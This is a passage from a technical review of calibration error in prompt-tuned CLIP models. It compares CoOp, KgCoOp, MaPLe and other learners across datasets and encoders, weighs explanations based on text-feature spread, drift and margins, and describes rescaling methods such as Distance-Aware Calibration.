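| EuroSAT | 57.0 | 64.7 | 11.88 | 0.34 |
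| DTD | 53.0 | 53.0 | 20.82 | 0.44 |
| FGVCAircraft | 27.7 | 24.8 | 30.44 | 0.40 |

CoOp's ECE varies by a factor of 18 across the datasets, but the ratio of its ECE to its error rate varies only by a factor of two. If nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence, its mean confidence on every dataset lies between a quarter and a half of the way from its accuracy to 100 per cent. CoOp's low ECE on OxfordPets therefore reflects its low error rate there, and does not show that it is less prone to overconfidence on novel classes in that dataset.

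The more accuracy CoOp loses on a dataset's novel classes, the more its ECE tends to exceed that of zero-shot CLIP, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in the same paper's results. UCF101, where CoOp loses 16 points of accuracy, fits this pattern.

The number of novel classes doesn't predict the calibration error. Caltech101, Food101, UCF101 and FGVCAircraft all have 50 novel classes, but CoOp's ECE in the 2024 study is about 4 on the first two, 19 on UCF101 and 28 on FGVCAircraft. EuroSAT has only five novel classes and an ECE close to that of StanfordCars, which has 98. Having few classes may make the result less stable, because if the text feature of one EuroSAT class is poorly placed, the model can get about a fifth of its answers wrong. ProDA's ECE on EuroSAT is 4.84 in the 2024 study and 21.85 in the 2026 papers.

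Sampling noise in small test sets raises ECE, but by far too little to explain CoOp's results. On the same 828 DTD images, CoOp's ECE is 20 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's. ECE is low on Caltech101, which has nearly as few images.

Datasets that require fine distinctions show no visible difference in calibration as a group. In the 2024 study, CoOp has an average ECE of 13.0 on the five datasets of pet breeds, car models, flower species, dishes and aircraft models, and 14.5 on the other six.

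Unusual class names are another possible cause, though this is a guess because none of these studies rated names by how unusual they are. FGVCAircraft uses designations such as "737-400", and many of DTD's names are adjectives, such as "striped", which fit awkwardly after "a photo of a". But the names in StanfordCars are just as technical, and CoOp's error there is below its average. There is more evidence for a related measure, the distance between the text features of novel and base names.

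On StanfordCars, CoOp's ECE also varies with the model when the class names and images stay the same. In *M-PFT*, it is 11.73 with CLIP but only 1.93 with SigLIP, a similar model. Without tuning, CLIP classifies 75 per cent of the novel car images correctly and SigLIP classifies 96 per cent. Technical names therefore do little harm when the model can already recognise what they refer to.

Zero-shot accuracy can't fully explain the differences in ECE, though. On SUN397, SigLIP is only 3 points more accurate than CLIP before tuning, but CoOp's ECE is 3.82 with SigLIP and 13.70 with CLIP. On EuroSAT, SigLIP is again slightly more accurate before tuning, but CoOp's ECE is higher with SigLIP (16.90) than with CLIP (11.88).

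Eleven datasets are also few for this kind of analysis. Two unrelated properties would have a rank correlation beyond ±0.62 about one time in twenty, and testing five properties raises the risk that one of them exceeds this threshold by chance. Without the three easiest datasets, the correlation of −0.81 shrinks to −0.57, which could easily arise by chance with eight datasets. Overconfidence is likely to be small where CLIP is nearly always right, but among harder datasets, zero-shot accuracy does not reliably predict whether CoOp's error will be 11 points or 19.

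### New names and unfamiliar images

Novel classes differ from base classes in both their names and their images, and either difference could cause the error. *M-PFT* includes a test in which mainly the images change. It evaluates MaPLe, tuned on ImageNet, on four variants of that dataset: new photographs, black-and-white sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that are especially hard for classifiers.

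MaPLe's ECE stays between 2.5 and 4.0 on all four datasets, compared with 2.4 to 8.3 for zero-shot CLIP. On the hard photographs, tuning lowers ECE from 8.34 to 2.52. Unfamiliar images alone therefore don't make MaPLe badly calibrated. But its ECE on ImageNet's own novel classes is 1.93, so new class names don't make it badly calibrated on this dataset either. The same test with CoOp, whose ECE on those classes is 10.69, would give better evidence on whether unfamiliar images or new names matter for calibration.

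### Base-class error on each dataset

In the 2024 study, CoOp's ECE on base classes is never above 6.5. Tuning reduces some large zero-shot ECE values, from 8.35 to 1.33 on EuroSAT and from 6.49 to 0.75 on Caltech101. ECE after tuning is highest on DTD (6.47) and FGVCAircraft (5.56), the two datasets where calibration is also worst on novel classes.

KgCoOp's calibration error on base classes varies more, from 1.35 on Food101 to 11.36 on StanfordCars. It is largest where tuning improved accuracy most. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that KgCoOp raises accuracy on EuroSAT's base classes from 57 to 86 per cent, with an ECE of 11.90. On Food101, accuracy rises by only half a point and ECE is 1.68. Across the paper's eleven datasets, the rank correlation between accuracy gain and ECE is about 0.9.

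This supports the explanation by Wang and colleagues (2025) that KgCoOp becomes underconfident because its penalty holds confidence back while accuracy improves. A tester can also treat a large gain in base-class accuracy from KgCoOp as a warning that the model's confidence on those classes is probably too low.

### More shots

Most published results use 16 shots. Wang and colleagues (2024) also varied the number and found miscalibration at every shot count they tried. *M-PFT* reports that for MaPLe, CoOp and CoCoOp at 4, 8, 16 and 32 shots, ECE tended to fall on base classes and rise on novel classes as the number of shots increased. Both papers plot these results but don't tabulate them, so the direction of the trend is better documented than its size.

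Calibration on base classes improves with more photographs because a prompt tuned on only four per class can fit accidental features of those photographs, such as their backgrounds. The confidence it learns may then be wrong for other photographs of the same class. With 32 photographs per class, these features matter less, and accuracy on the training images is a better guide to accuracy on new ones.

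This account implies that a model tuned on very few images is overconfident on base classes. *M-PFT* treats calibration error on these classes as underconfidence, which could occur if training ends while confidence is still below accuracy. ECE is high in either case, but the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at each shot count would distinguish them.

More data can have the opposite effect on novel classes because all of it comes from base classes. The training loss neither improves accuracy on novel classes nor penalizes confident mistakes on them. Each additional base image further tunes the prompt to separate the base class names, which also shifts the text embeddings of the novel names as a side effect.

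There is a simpler possible cause, which is that more shots usually mean longer training. If the number of passes through the data (epochs) stays fixed, then

updates = epochs · base classes · shots / batch size

With the 2024 settings for CoOp (200 epochs and batches of 32 images), tuning on DTD's 24 base classes takes 600 updates at 4 shots and 4,800 at 32 shots. The additional updates can move the prompt further from its starting point, so an increase in error on novel classes from 4 to 32 shots could come from the additional images, the additional updates or both.

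An experiment could separate the effect of more shots from the effect of more updates by changing the number of shots while keeping the number of updates fixed. If error on novel classes no longer rose with the number of shots, a user could keep all the labelled images and train for less time. None of the studies discussed here reports such an experiment.

At 16 shots, CoOp trains for about 500 updates on EuroSAT and 50,000 on ImageNet, but its ECE on novel classes is slightly higher on EuroSAT. Longer training therefore doesn't guarantee a larger error, though the two datasets differ in too many other ways to show what it does on either one.

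### Training settings

Each learner has its own training settings, so comparing two learners often also means comparing two amounts of training. The next table lists the settings Wang and colleagues (2024) used, the resulting number of updates on DTD, and each learner's ECE on DTD's novel classes.

| Learner | Epochs | Batch size | Learning rate | Prompt vectors | Updates on DTD | Novel ECE on DTD |
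|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 200 | 32 | 0.002 | 16 | 2,400 | 26.86 |
| KgCoOp | 200 | 32 | 0.002 | 16 | 2,400 | 7.03 |
| ProGrad | 100 | 32 | 0.002 | 16 | 1,200 | 4.22 |
| ProDA | 100 | 4 | 0.001 | 16 | 9,600 | 8.22 |
| PromptSRC | 50 | 4 | 0.0025 | 4 | 4,800 | 5.79 |
| CoCoOp | 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 4 | 3,840 | 15.71 |
| MaPLe | 5 | 4 | 0.0026 | 2 | 480 | 15.71 |

CoOp and KgCoOp have identical settings, so the settings can't explain the 20-point difference between them on DTD. The comparison between CoOp and CoCoOp is much less clear because CoCoOp trains for 10 epochs instead of 200 and learns 4 shared vectors instead of 16. Its lower ECE could come from its image-dependent prompts, its use of fewer vectors or its training for fewer epochs.

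The number of updates alone doesn't explain the differences in calibration between learners. MaPLe has the fewest updates but an ECE of 15.71 on DTD, while ProDA has the most and an ECE of 8.22. However, a single update can move one learner's text features much further than another's, so longer training could still worsen a given learner's calibration.

CoOp's ECE of 25.70 on the base classes of FGVCAircraft in the 2026 papers is probably due more to a poor training run than to a difference in settings. *M-PFT* reports ECEs of 2.62 and 3.12 for CoOp on the same classes with two other CLIP encoders. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, a separately tuned CoOp model with temperature scaling also reaches 42.0 per cent accuracy on these classes, compared with 35.2 per cent for the model with the high ECE.

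CoOp's large error on novel aircraft isn't specific to that run. In the 2024 study, CoOp's ECE is 28.44 on novel aircraft and 5.56 on base aircraft.

The words used to initialize the prompt can also change the result. *M-PFT* tests MaPLe with four starting templates, including "a picture of a [class]" and "a photo of the cool [class]", and describes ordinary MaPLe as sensitive to the choice. Anyone comparing two learners should start both from the same words where their designs allow it.

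### Different CLIP encoders

OpenAI released CLIP with several image encoders, each trained together with its own text encoder. Most calibration results are for ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches and needs less compute. RN50 (ResNet-50) is a convolutional network, an older design.

Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the three on the novel classes of Flowers102.

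| Encoder | CoOp | CoCoOp | ProGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 15.72 | 6.00 | 4.10 |
| ViT-B/32 | 21.07 | 9.71 | 5.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 18.34 | 11.49 | 5.45 |

The three learners rank in the same order by ECE with every encoder, but the gaps between them vary. CoCoOp's ECE is nearly twice as high with ViT-B/16 as with RN50. CoOp has its highest ECE with ViT-B/32, while the other two learners have theirs with ViT-B/16.

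*M-PFT* reports CoOp's ECE on the novel classes of ten datasets.

| Dataset | RN50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 2.10 | 2.30 | 1.67 |
| Caltech101 | 3.57 | 3.29 | 2.16 |
| Food101 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 3.03 |
| StanfordCars | 8.08 | 8.53 | 11.73 |
| EuroSAT | 22.18 | 17.18 | 11.88 |
| Flowers102 | 10.24 | 13.28 | 12.13 |
| SUN397 | 9.07 | 8.57 | 13.70 |
| UCF101 | 13.47 | 10.32 | 18.74 |
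| DTD | 5.47 | 19.74 | 20.82 |
| FGVCAircraft | 18.75 | 16.75 | 30.44 |
| Average | 9.38 | 10.13 | 12.63 |

With all three encoders, CoOp has a high ECE on most of the harder datasets and a low ECE on OxfordPets, Caltech101 and Food101. The ECE on an individual dataset can still vary widely between encoders. DTD is among the worst datasets with either transformer but has an ECE of only 5.47 with RN50. EuroSAT is the worst dataset with RN50 but ranks near the middle with ViT-B/16.

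Average ECE rises with accuracy across the encoders, which is the opposite of the pattern across datasets. CoOp classifies 59.6 per cent of the novel images correctly with RN50, 65.1 per cent with ViT-B/32 and 69.3 per cent with ViT-B/16. A more accurate encoder would therefore give more correct answers but not necessarily better calibrated confidence.

This comparison is limited because neither paper gives zero-shot ECE for RN50 or ViT-B/32, so it isn't clear how much of their error came from tuning. Also, at least one of the ViT-B/16 values, the 13.70 on SUN397, is the same as in the 2024 study, so the last column may mix models with different training settings. That second problem doesn't affect the comparison between RN50 and ViT-B/32, whose averages differ by less than a point.

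### Settings to vary before generalizing

The random seed, including the choice of training images, is the first thing to vary, and the number of runs needed depends on the dataset. *M-PFT* reports that the standard deviation of MMRL's ECE on novel classes over three runs is 0.12 points on DTD, 1.03 on EuroSAT and 2.08 on FGVCAircraft. If two learners both had a standard deviation of 2.08, their three-run averages would have to differ by about 3.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The paper also lists a standard deviation of exactly zero on SUN397 for both accuracy and ECE, so those three runs were probably not independent.

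The studies appear to share one fixed split of each dataset into base and novel classes, so repeating a run with another seed leaves the novel classes unchanged. EuroSAT's ten classes can be divided into five base and five novel classes in 252 ways. Testing several splits would show whether a high ECE is due to the dataset or to the particular classes chosen as novel.

Training length should be tested next, with the number of shots held fixed, because this requires no additional labels. A tester can save the prompt at several points during one run and compute accuracy and the signed gap for each. If the gap on novel classes keeps growing after accuracy on base classes has levelled off, stopping earlier is an obvious remedy.

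For a decision about one application, testing the encoder and class names it will use is enough. A general claim about a prompt learner requires tests with more than one encoder and on a range of datasets, including some on which CLIP performs poorly. Good calibration on OxfordPets, Food101 and Caltech101 alone is weak evidence for such a claim, because even CoOp is nearly well calibrated on them.

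## What tuning changes in the text features

CoOp leaves CLIP's image vectors unchanged, so any change in accuracy or confidence must come from the text features. The papers that measured the calibration error on novel classes also proposed explanations for it, which differ on how the text features move.

| Explanation | Proposed change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | All class names move apart, which raises confidence everywhere | Wang and colleagues (2025) |
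| Distance | Some novel names lie far from the base names, and the model is overconfident on these | Wang and colleagues (2024) |
| Margins | The top class's lead over the runner-up shrinks on base classes and grows on novel ones | *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* |
| Drift and collapse | Base names crowd together, and names move away from their zero-shot positions | *M-PFT* |

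Experiments show that holding text features near their zero-shot positions improves calibration on novel classes. Doing so prevents several of these changes at once, so the experiments don't show which one harms calibration.

### Spread

Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that cross-entropy, by raising the correct class's logit above the others, pushes the features of base names apart, and that it does the same to novel names because they use the same prompt. The gap between the top logit and the rest then widens on every image, which raises confidence. Accuracy also rises on base classes, but not on novel ones.

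They measure spread with a feature divergence (FD) score. For each text feature w_i, it takes the average distance to the M nearest other features, and then averages over all N classes:

FD = (1/N) Σ_i (1/M) Σ_{j near i} dist(w_i, w_j)

Suppose "beagle" is at distance 0.2 from "boxer" and 0.3 from "pug", and "boxer" is at distance 0.4 from "pug". With M = 1, the score is the average of each class's distance to its nearest neighbor (0.2, 0.2 and 0.3), which is about 0.23. With M = 2, it averages the distances to both other classes and comes to 0.30. The paper gives cosine similarity as an example of the distance, but similarity is higher when features are closer. Since a higher score is supposed to mean more spread, the distance is presumably one minus the cosine similarity.

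The main experiment, on UCF101, varies the weight λ of KgCoOp's penalty. At λ = 0, where KgCoOp reduces to plain CoOp, the FD score is well above zero-shot CLIP's on both base and novel class names. As λ grows, both scores fall towards the zero-shot level. CoCoOp, MaPLe, PromptSRC and CoPrompt also have higher FD scores and higher average confidence than zero-shot CLIP on both the base and novel classes of UCF101.

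This sweep is better evidence than a comparison of different learners because only one setting changes. But the penalty pulls each base name towards its own zero-shot position, so a larger λ not only changes spread but also reduces drift and can preserve accuracy on novel classes. The results would be much the same if drift caused the overconfidence and spread were a side effect.

Wang and colleagues also plot the gap between the highest logit and the average of the others on DTD. Tuning with CoOp or any of the four other learners widens this gap on both base and novel classes. The gap links the text features to the softmax more directly than the FD score does, but the paper gives no numbers for it.

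### From logit variance to confidence

The same paper proves that more variable logits give higher expected confidence in a simple case. There are two classes, and their logits z_1 and z_2 are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model's confidence is

p_max = 1 / (1 + exp(−|z_1 − z_2|))

The mean of the distribution cancels out in the difference z_1 − z_2. This difference has standard deviation σ√2, so a larger σ makes large differences more common and raises expected confidence. Integrating gives an expected confidence of about 73 per cent for σ = 1 and 83 per cent for σ = 2.

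The proof is sound, but it assumes that the logits are unrelated to the correct answer, so the classifier is right half the time whatever σ is. Real logits depend on the image, and similar class names tend to have similar logits. The proposition therefore shows that greater variance can raise confidence without improving accuracy, but it does not show that this happens in CoOp.

A more general version does not assume a normal distribution. Multiplying every text feature's offset from a common centre by a factor s also multiplies every difference between two logits by s, ignoring the rescaling of features to length one. When s is above 1, this raises confidence on every image whose logits are not all equal, for any number of classes.

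Such even spreading doesn't change the order of the logits, so every prediction stays the same. It therefore can't explain CoOp's loss of accuracy on novel classes, which accounts for most of the growth in CoOp's signed gap in the 2025 results. Tuning must also change how the text features of the novel class names are arranged relative to each other. Spreading could still explain the part of the error that comes from higher confidence.

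### Distance from the base names

Wang and colleagues (2024) projected the image and text features for DTD onto two dimensions to see where novel names lie relative to base names. In zero-shot CLIP, the text features formed one fairly compact group. After tuning with CoOp, a visible gap separated the base names from the novel names.

To measure this for a single novel name, they define its proximity to the base names as

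P(w_i) = exp(−(1/K) Σ_{j near i} ‖w_i − w_j‖)

where the sum runs over the K nearest base text features, usually five. If all five have a cosine of 0.9 with the novel name, each is 0.45 away and the proximity is 0.64. With cosines of 0.8, the distance is 0.63 and the proximity 0.53. Names far from the base classes therefore have low proximity.

On StanfordCars, the model tended to have higher confidence and a larger positive signed gap on novel classes with lower proximity. For DTD and SUN397, the researchers plotted the ratio of a name's proximity after tuning to its proximity before. Confidence was again higher for names with a low ratio, which links the pattern to how the names' text features moved during tuning and not just to how unusual the names were from the start.

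Wang and colleagues suggest that tuning aligns images with the base names, and that novel names may no longer match their own images well. This is plausible, but distance from the base names can't raise confidence directly. In the standard test, the softmax for a novel image includes only the novel names, so moving the base text features further away would not change any probability.

Low proximity to the base names must therefore be correlated with another factor that affects confidence. A name far from the base names may also be far from the other novel names, so that other names score lower on the images the model assigns to it. Alternatively, the prompt may have less predictable effects on names unlike those it was tuned on, and so change their text features more. The class-level plots are consistent with both explanations.

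### Margins

According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, tuning reduces the gap between the highest and second-highest logits on base classes, causing underconfidence, and inflates it on novel classes, causing overconfidence.

This lead is closely related to confidence. If the top logit leads the runner-up by m and there are N classes, then

1 / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−m)) ≤ confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

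With 50 classes and a margin of 5 between the top two logits, confidence is between 75 and 99.3 per cent. It is lowest when all the other classes tie with the runner-up and highest when they are far behind it. Saying that margins are inflated on novel classes is therefore nearly the same as saying that confidence is too high there, and it doesn't explain what tuning did to the text features.

The paper's scatter plots also compare ECE with how much the margin varies, not with its size. As the margin varies more, ECE falls on base classes and rises on novel classes. But how much margins vary doesn't determine their average size, so these correlations don't establish that tuning narrowed the margins on one set of classes and widened them on the other.

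For base classes, narrower margins are also hard to reconcile with the published accuracy and ECE. Over the ten datasets in *M-PFT*, MaPLe's accuracy on base classes is 82.4 per cent and its ECE is 3.29, so its mean confidence is at least 79.1 per cent. Zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence is at most 73.0 per cent. Tuning therefore raised mean confidence by at least 6 points, which would be surprising if the top class's lead over the others had generally shrunk. MaPLe can still be underconfident because its accuracy rose by more than that, 13 points.

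In one experiment, the 2026 margin paper adds a term to MaPLe's loss that raises the average margin on the training images and reduces the margin's variance. Here the margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when the model is wrong. The paper reports that this term alone cuts ECE on novel classes from 5.76 to 5.09.

The two averages cover different datasets, and the second contains an error. The baseline's 5.76 includes ImageNet, while the margin term's 5.09 leaves it out. Without ImageNet, the baseline averages 6.15, and so do the ten values listed for the margin term. With that term, ECE fell from 11.68 to 6.01 on EuroSAT but rose from 11.67 to 15.76 on Flowers102, and the changes across the ten datasets cancelled out. Enlarging and stabilizing margins on base images had no consistent effect on ECE for novel classes.

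### Drift and collapse

*M-PFT* describes the same problem in terms of two angles. θ_jk is the angle between the text features of classes j and k, and θ_j is the angle between class j's tuned and zero-shot features. The paper proposes that tuning makes θ_jk too small on base classes (collapse), which limits confidence. It also proposes that tuning makes θ_j too large on novel classes (drift), which inflates confidence.

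The argument about collapse starts from the ratio of two classes' probabilities. Its logarithm is the scale of 100 times the dot product of the image vector and the difference w_j − w_k. Because the image vector has length one, the dot product can't exceed the length of that difference. Two unit vectors at an angle θ_jk are 2 sin(θ_jk/2) apart, so

|log(p_j / p_k)| ≤ 200 · sin(θ_jk / 2)

As the angle approaches zero, the two probabilities must become equal, but the bound is very loose at larger angles. With two classes, it guarantees confidence below 90 per cent only if the angle is under about 1.3 degrees, which means a cosine above 0.9997. Crowding can still lower confidence at much larger angles, because more similar text features usually give more similar logits. But the bound alone doesn't show that crowding explains underconfidence.

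The same reasoning gives a limit on drift. If class j's text feature moves by an angle θ_j, then

|change in logit j| ≤ 200 · sin(θ_j / 2)

A drift of only 2 degrees in a text feature can change a logit by up to 3.5. If two classes were tied, that would be enough to raise the confidence of one of them to 97 per cent.

The bound doesn't give the direction of the change, so drift can raise or lower a logit. It also covers one logit at a time, and a shift common to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Drift is harmful only when the text features of class names move differently from each other in directions in which the image vectors have nonzero components.

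The paper also compares datasets by what it calls the angular margin, θ_jk − θ_j. Datasets with a larger margin tend to have lower ECE, although the paper calls the correlation for base classes weak. Combining the two angles into one number makes it harder to tell whether separation or lack of drift is associated with good calibration.

### Do class names spread or crowd together?

Two of these explanations contradict each other on base classes. Wang and colleagues (2025) report that tuning spreads text features apart and widens the logit gap, while *M-PFT* attributes underconfidence to text features that have moved too close together. The disagreement can't be due only to different prompt learners, because Wang and colleagues also found greater spread with MaPLe, which *M-PFT* uses in its main ablation.

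The two descriptions may differ partly because they use different numbers of neighbours. *M-PFT* measures crowding by each class's single closest neighbour, which corresponds to the FD score with M = 1. If Wang and colleagues used a larger M, both descriptions could be true of the same model, because most class names could move apart while a few similar pairs, such as two species of lily, moved closer together.

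The logit measures can also disagree, because Wang and colleagues subtract the average of all other logits from the highest one, whereas the margin explanation subtracts only the second-highest. Here is an invented example with five classes.

| | Top logit | Runner-up | Other three | Lead over runner-up | Lead over average | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 28 | 26 | 24 each | 2 | 3.5 | 84% |
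| After tuning | 30 | 29 | 22 each | 1 | 6.25 | 73% |

The top class's lead over the average nearly doubles, but its lead over the runner-up halves and confidence falls. Wider gaps on DTD therefore don't guarantee higher confidence. This pattern can't be typical of base classes, though, because their mean confidence rose.

The papers more likely disagree because they make different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compare the same class names before and after tuning, while the correlations in *M-PFT* compare one dataset with another. Some datasets contain classes with similar names that are also hard to tell apart in photographs, as aircraft variants probably are. Crowded text features and high ECE could then occur together across datasets even if tuning had spread the class names' features apart in every dataset.

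The before-and-after comparison is the better evidence of how tuning changes the angles between the text features of class names. It suggests that tuning spreads them apart, but the FD scores come from a single dataset, UCF101.

Greater spread isn't always bad for calibration either. C-TPT, which tunes the prompt on one unlabelled test image at a time, increases the spread of text features to reduce calibration error. Its setting is different, but its approach still shows that spread alone doesn't determine whether a model is overconfident.

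### Separating and anchoring the text features

Correlations can't settle which change matters, so experiments that alter the text features on purpose are more useful. *M-PFT* adds two terms to MaPLe's cross-entropy loss:

separation = (1/N) Σ_j max_{k≠j} cos(w_j, w_k)

anchoring = (1/N) Σ_j θ_j²

Minimizing the first term pushes each class name's text feature away from its closest neighbour, while minimizing the second keeps it near its zero-shot position. Both terms act on base names during tuning and affect novel names only through what the classes share. The results are averages over ten datasets.

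| Training loss | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Novel accuracy | Novel ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 82.41 | 3.29 | 75.64 | 6.18 |
| With separation | 81.74 | 2.49 | 72.06 | 6.80 |
| With anchoring | 82.64 | 3.25 | 75.36 | 4.28 |
| With both | 82.38 | 2.80 | 76.10 | 4.08 |

Separation raises average ECE on novel classes, as one would expect if spread caused overconfidence, but mean confidence probably fell, as noted earlier. ECE rises on five datasets and falls on the other five, and the increases on DTD and SUN397 alone are larger than the net increase over all ten.

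The next table shows four of the datasets. The last column gives the upper limit on mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE), which is close to the actual value if the calibration error is mostly overconfidence.

| Dataset, novel classes | Accuracy, before and after separation | ECE, before and after | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 58.47 → 53.42 | 12.16 → 17.14 | 70.6 → 70.6 |
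| SUN397 | 78.20 → 76.68 | 2.21 → 5.45 | 80.4 → 82.1 |
| FGVCAircraft | 34.53 → 25.27 | 11.61 → 12.13 | 46.1 → 37.4 |
| EuroSAT | 75.90 → 58.02 | 11.68 → 9.30 | 87.6 → 67.3 |

ECE rose most on DTD, where the drop in accuracy can explain the whole increase. SUN397 better fits the explanation that spreading the text features apart raises confidence, because ECE rose by twice as much as accuracy fell. On FGVCAircraft and EuroSAT, confidence probably dropped. Pushing the base class names apart therefore did more to lower accuracy on novel classes than to raise confidence.

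The improvement on base classes is ambiguous for a similar reason. Average ECE fell by 0.8 points, but accuracy also fell by 0.7. If the whole error was underconfidence, mean confidence hardly changed, and the gap between confidence and accuracy closed mainly because accuracy fell. The clearest exception is StanfordCars, where ECE fell from 7.25 to 3.60 with almost no loss of accuracy, so separation may well have corrected underconfidence there as the paper proposes.

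The effect of anchoring is easier to interpret. Anchoring lowers ECE on novel classes by 1.9 points while changing accuracy by only 0.3, so the improvement can't come from more correct answers. If MaPLe's error is mostly overconfidence, anchoring reduced its mean confidence by about 2 points. This is good evidence that moving class names away from their zero-shot positions affects confidence as well as accuracy.

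When anchoring is used, adding separation does not visibly worsen calibration. The paper also varies the weights of the two terms on Food101, Caltech101 and Flowers102, apparently with MaPLe on SigLIP, since the averages match its results for that combination. With the anchoring weight at 1.4, raising the separation weight from 0 to 1 lowers ECE on base classes from 1.72 to 1.02, while ECE on novel classes stays between 1.69 and 1.98 without a clear trend. With the separation weight at 0.4, removing anchoring raises ECE on novel classes from 1.69 to 3.29.

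These results count against the idea that pushing base names apart is enough to cause overconfidence on novel ones. They don't refute the spread explanation, because the paper doesn't report how far apart the novel names were at each setting, and anchoring may have kept the novel names from spreading.

### Why anchoring can't identify the cause

Anchoring affects CoOp most. In a test that wouldn't be possible in practice, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the features of the actual novel class names close to their zero-shot values during tuning. ECE on novel classes fell from 14.58 to 4.34, while ECE on base classes barely changed, from 3.07 to 3.13. Anchoring random dictionary words instead lowered novel-class ECE to 7.33.

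This result would be expected under each of the proposed explanations, so it does not prove that drift is the cause. If anchoring held the novel names exactly in place, CoOp would give the same probabilities as zero-shot CLIP on every novel image, with the same accuracy and an ECE of 4.61. The spread, the margins and the distances among novel names would also return to their old values.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* includes a moment-matching term, which keeps the mean and covariance of the base text features close to their zero-shot values. The mean is the centre of the group of features, and the covariance describes how far the group extends in each direction. This constraint is weaker than holding every feature in place, because the features of individual names can still move as long as the group keeps its position and shape.

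| MaPLe's training loss | Novel accuracy | Novel ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.64 | 6.15 |
| With margin term | 75.74 | 6.15 |
| With margin term and direct alignment | 74.65 | 5.17 |
| With margin term and moment matching | 75.63 | 4.48 |

The first two ECE values are averages recalculated from the paper's results for the ten datasets. Moment matching lowers ECE by 1.7 points with almost no change in accuracy. In the paper's plot of errors on novel classes by confidence, moment matching moves errors out of the most confident bins. Direct alignment, which ties each name to its own zero-shot feature, reduces ECE less and lowers accuracy by a point.

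This suggests that the overall shape of the text features matters, and that the features of individual class names don't need to stay in place. It is the best support so far for spread as a cause of excess confidence. The evidence is limited because the two constraints may have differed in strength, and because moment matching fixes the centre of the group as well as its spread. Constraining only the covariance would separate the effect of the spread from that of the centre.

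Calibration error can also rise when the text features don't move. Visual prompt tuning leaves them unchanged, but its ECE on the novel classes of DTD is 13.04, compared with 8.89 for zero-shot CLIP in the same study. The increase must come from the image side, and part of MaPLe's error may come from there too.

### Measurements that would decide between the explanations

CoOp is the best learner for a direct test because it changes only the text features. The test requires the image vectors and two sets of text features for the same novel class names, one from the hand-written prompt and one from the tuned prompt. These are enough to compute every quantity in dispute, including the angle to the nearest name, the average angle between names, the drift, and both versions of the logit gap. Reporting all of them on the same datasets would show whether the papers disagree about the facts or only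 about what to measure.

The tester can then separate the spread of the logits from their arrangement without further tuning. For each image, the tester computes the standard deviation of the logits across the novel class names, then averages it over all images. Multiplying one model's logits by a constant matches their average spread to the other model's without changing the predictions. Doing this in both directions produces two mixed models, each with one model's arrangement and the other's spread.

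| Logits | Spread set to | Accuracy | Result if spread is the main cause of excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp's level | zero-shot CLIP's | confidence rises well above the zero-shot level |
| CoOp | zero-shot level | CoOp's | confidence falls back to about the zero-shot level |

If confidence hardly changes in either model, the spread of the logits did not raise it. The second model may remain overconfident even if its confidence falls, because it keeps CoOp's lower accuracy. That remaining overconfidence would come from how tuning rearranged the text features of the class names.

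A test of drift should first subtract the movement that all the novel names share, since a common shift has little effect on the probabilities. If drift matters, the remaining movement should predict which classes become overconfident. The distance explanation should also be tested class by class. If a name's distance from the base names no longer predicts its signed gap once its distance from the other novel names is held constant, isolation is the better explanation.

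Margins should be compared before and after tuning on the same images, separately for right and wrong answers. Larger margins on wrong answers are the overconfidence that needs explaining, while on right answers they are harmless or even useful. The same comparison on images from the base classes would show directly whether tuning narrows their margins.

The prompts saved during one run to test training length would also show which changes come first. If the text features of the novel class names spread apart and confidence rises while accuracy is still at the zero-shot level, spread can cause overconfidence without any loss of accuracy. If accuracy falls first and confidence stays the same, the rearrangement of the features is the more important change.

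## Correcting confidence on novel classes

Some methods reduce a tuned model's overconfidence on novel classes by rescaling its confidence after tuning, and others by adding a term to the training loss. Neither kind needs labelled images of the novel classes. For CoOp, the strongest methods lower average expected calibration error (ECE) on novel classes from about 12.5 to just under 5. Zero-shot CLIP is still slightly better calibrated on these classes and is also more accurate, so it is often the better choice for them.

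A temperature fitted on labelled base images doesn't fix overconfidence on novel classes, because it corrects the error on base classes, which is different. It lowered CoOp's average ECE on novel classes only from 13.84 to 12.95.

### Rescaling confidence after tuning

Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed Distance-Aware Calibration (DAC), which builds on their finding that a model tends to be overconfident on names whose text features have moved away from the base names. For each novel name c, DAC divides the name's proximity to the base names after tuning by its proximity before tuning:

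γ(c) = P_tuned(c) / P_zero-shot(c)

Proximity is the exponential of minus the average distance to the five nearest base names, so the ratio simplifies to

γ(c) = exp(d_zero-shot − d_tuned)

where d is that average distance. When the model predicts a novel name, DAC multiplies the logit scale of 100 by that name's γ. When it predicts a base name, the scale stays at 100. All the logits for an image change by the same factor, so the prediction doesn't change.

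If a novel name's average distance from its nearest base names grows from 0.45 to 0.63, γ is exp(−0.18), or 0.84, and the scale drops to 84. If the name's logit was 3 higher than that of the only other likely class before this change, its confidence falls from 95 to 92 per cent.

DAC needs only the class names and the two prompts, and it adds almost nothing to the running time. But its formula doesn't measure how overconfident the model is, so the correction can be too weak or too strong.

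DAC lowered CoOp's average ECE on novel classes from 13.84 to 7.00. It also lowered ECE for CoCoOp (6.29 to 4.82) and MaPLe (5.77 to 4.61), but changed it by less than half a point for the other four learners in the study.

On DTD, rescaling made CoOp's confident answers clearly more reliable, which benefits a program that accepts only those answers. The share of wrong answers fell from 52–62 to 21–31 per cent at confidences of 80 to 90 per cent, and from 19–29 to at most 9 per cent above that. The bins don't contain the same answers before and after, because rescaling moves images into lower bins.

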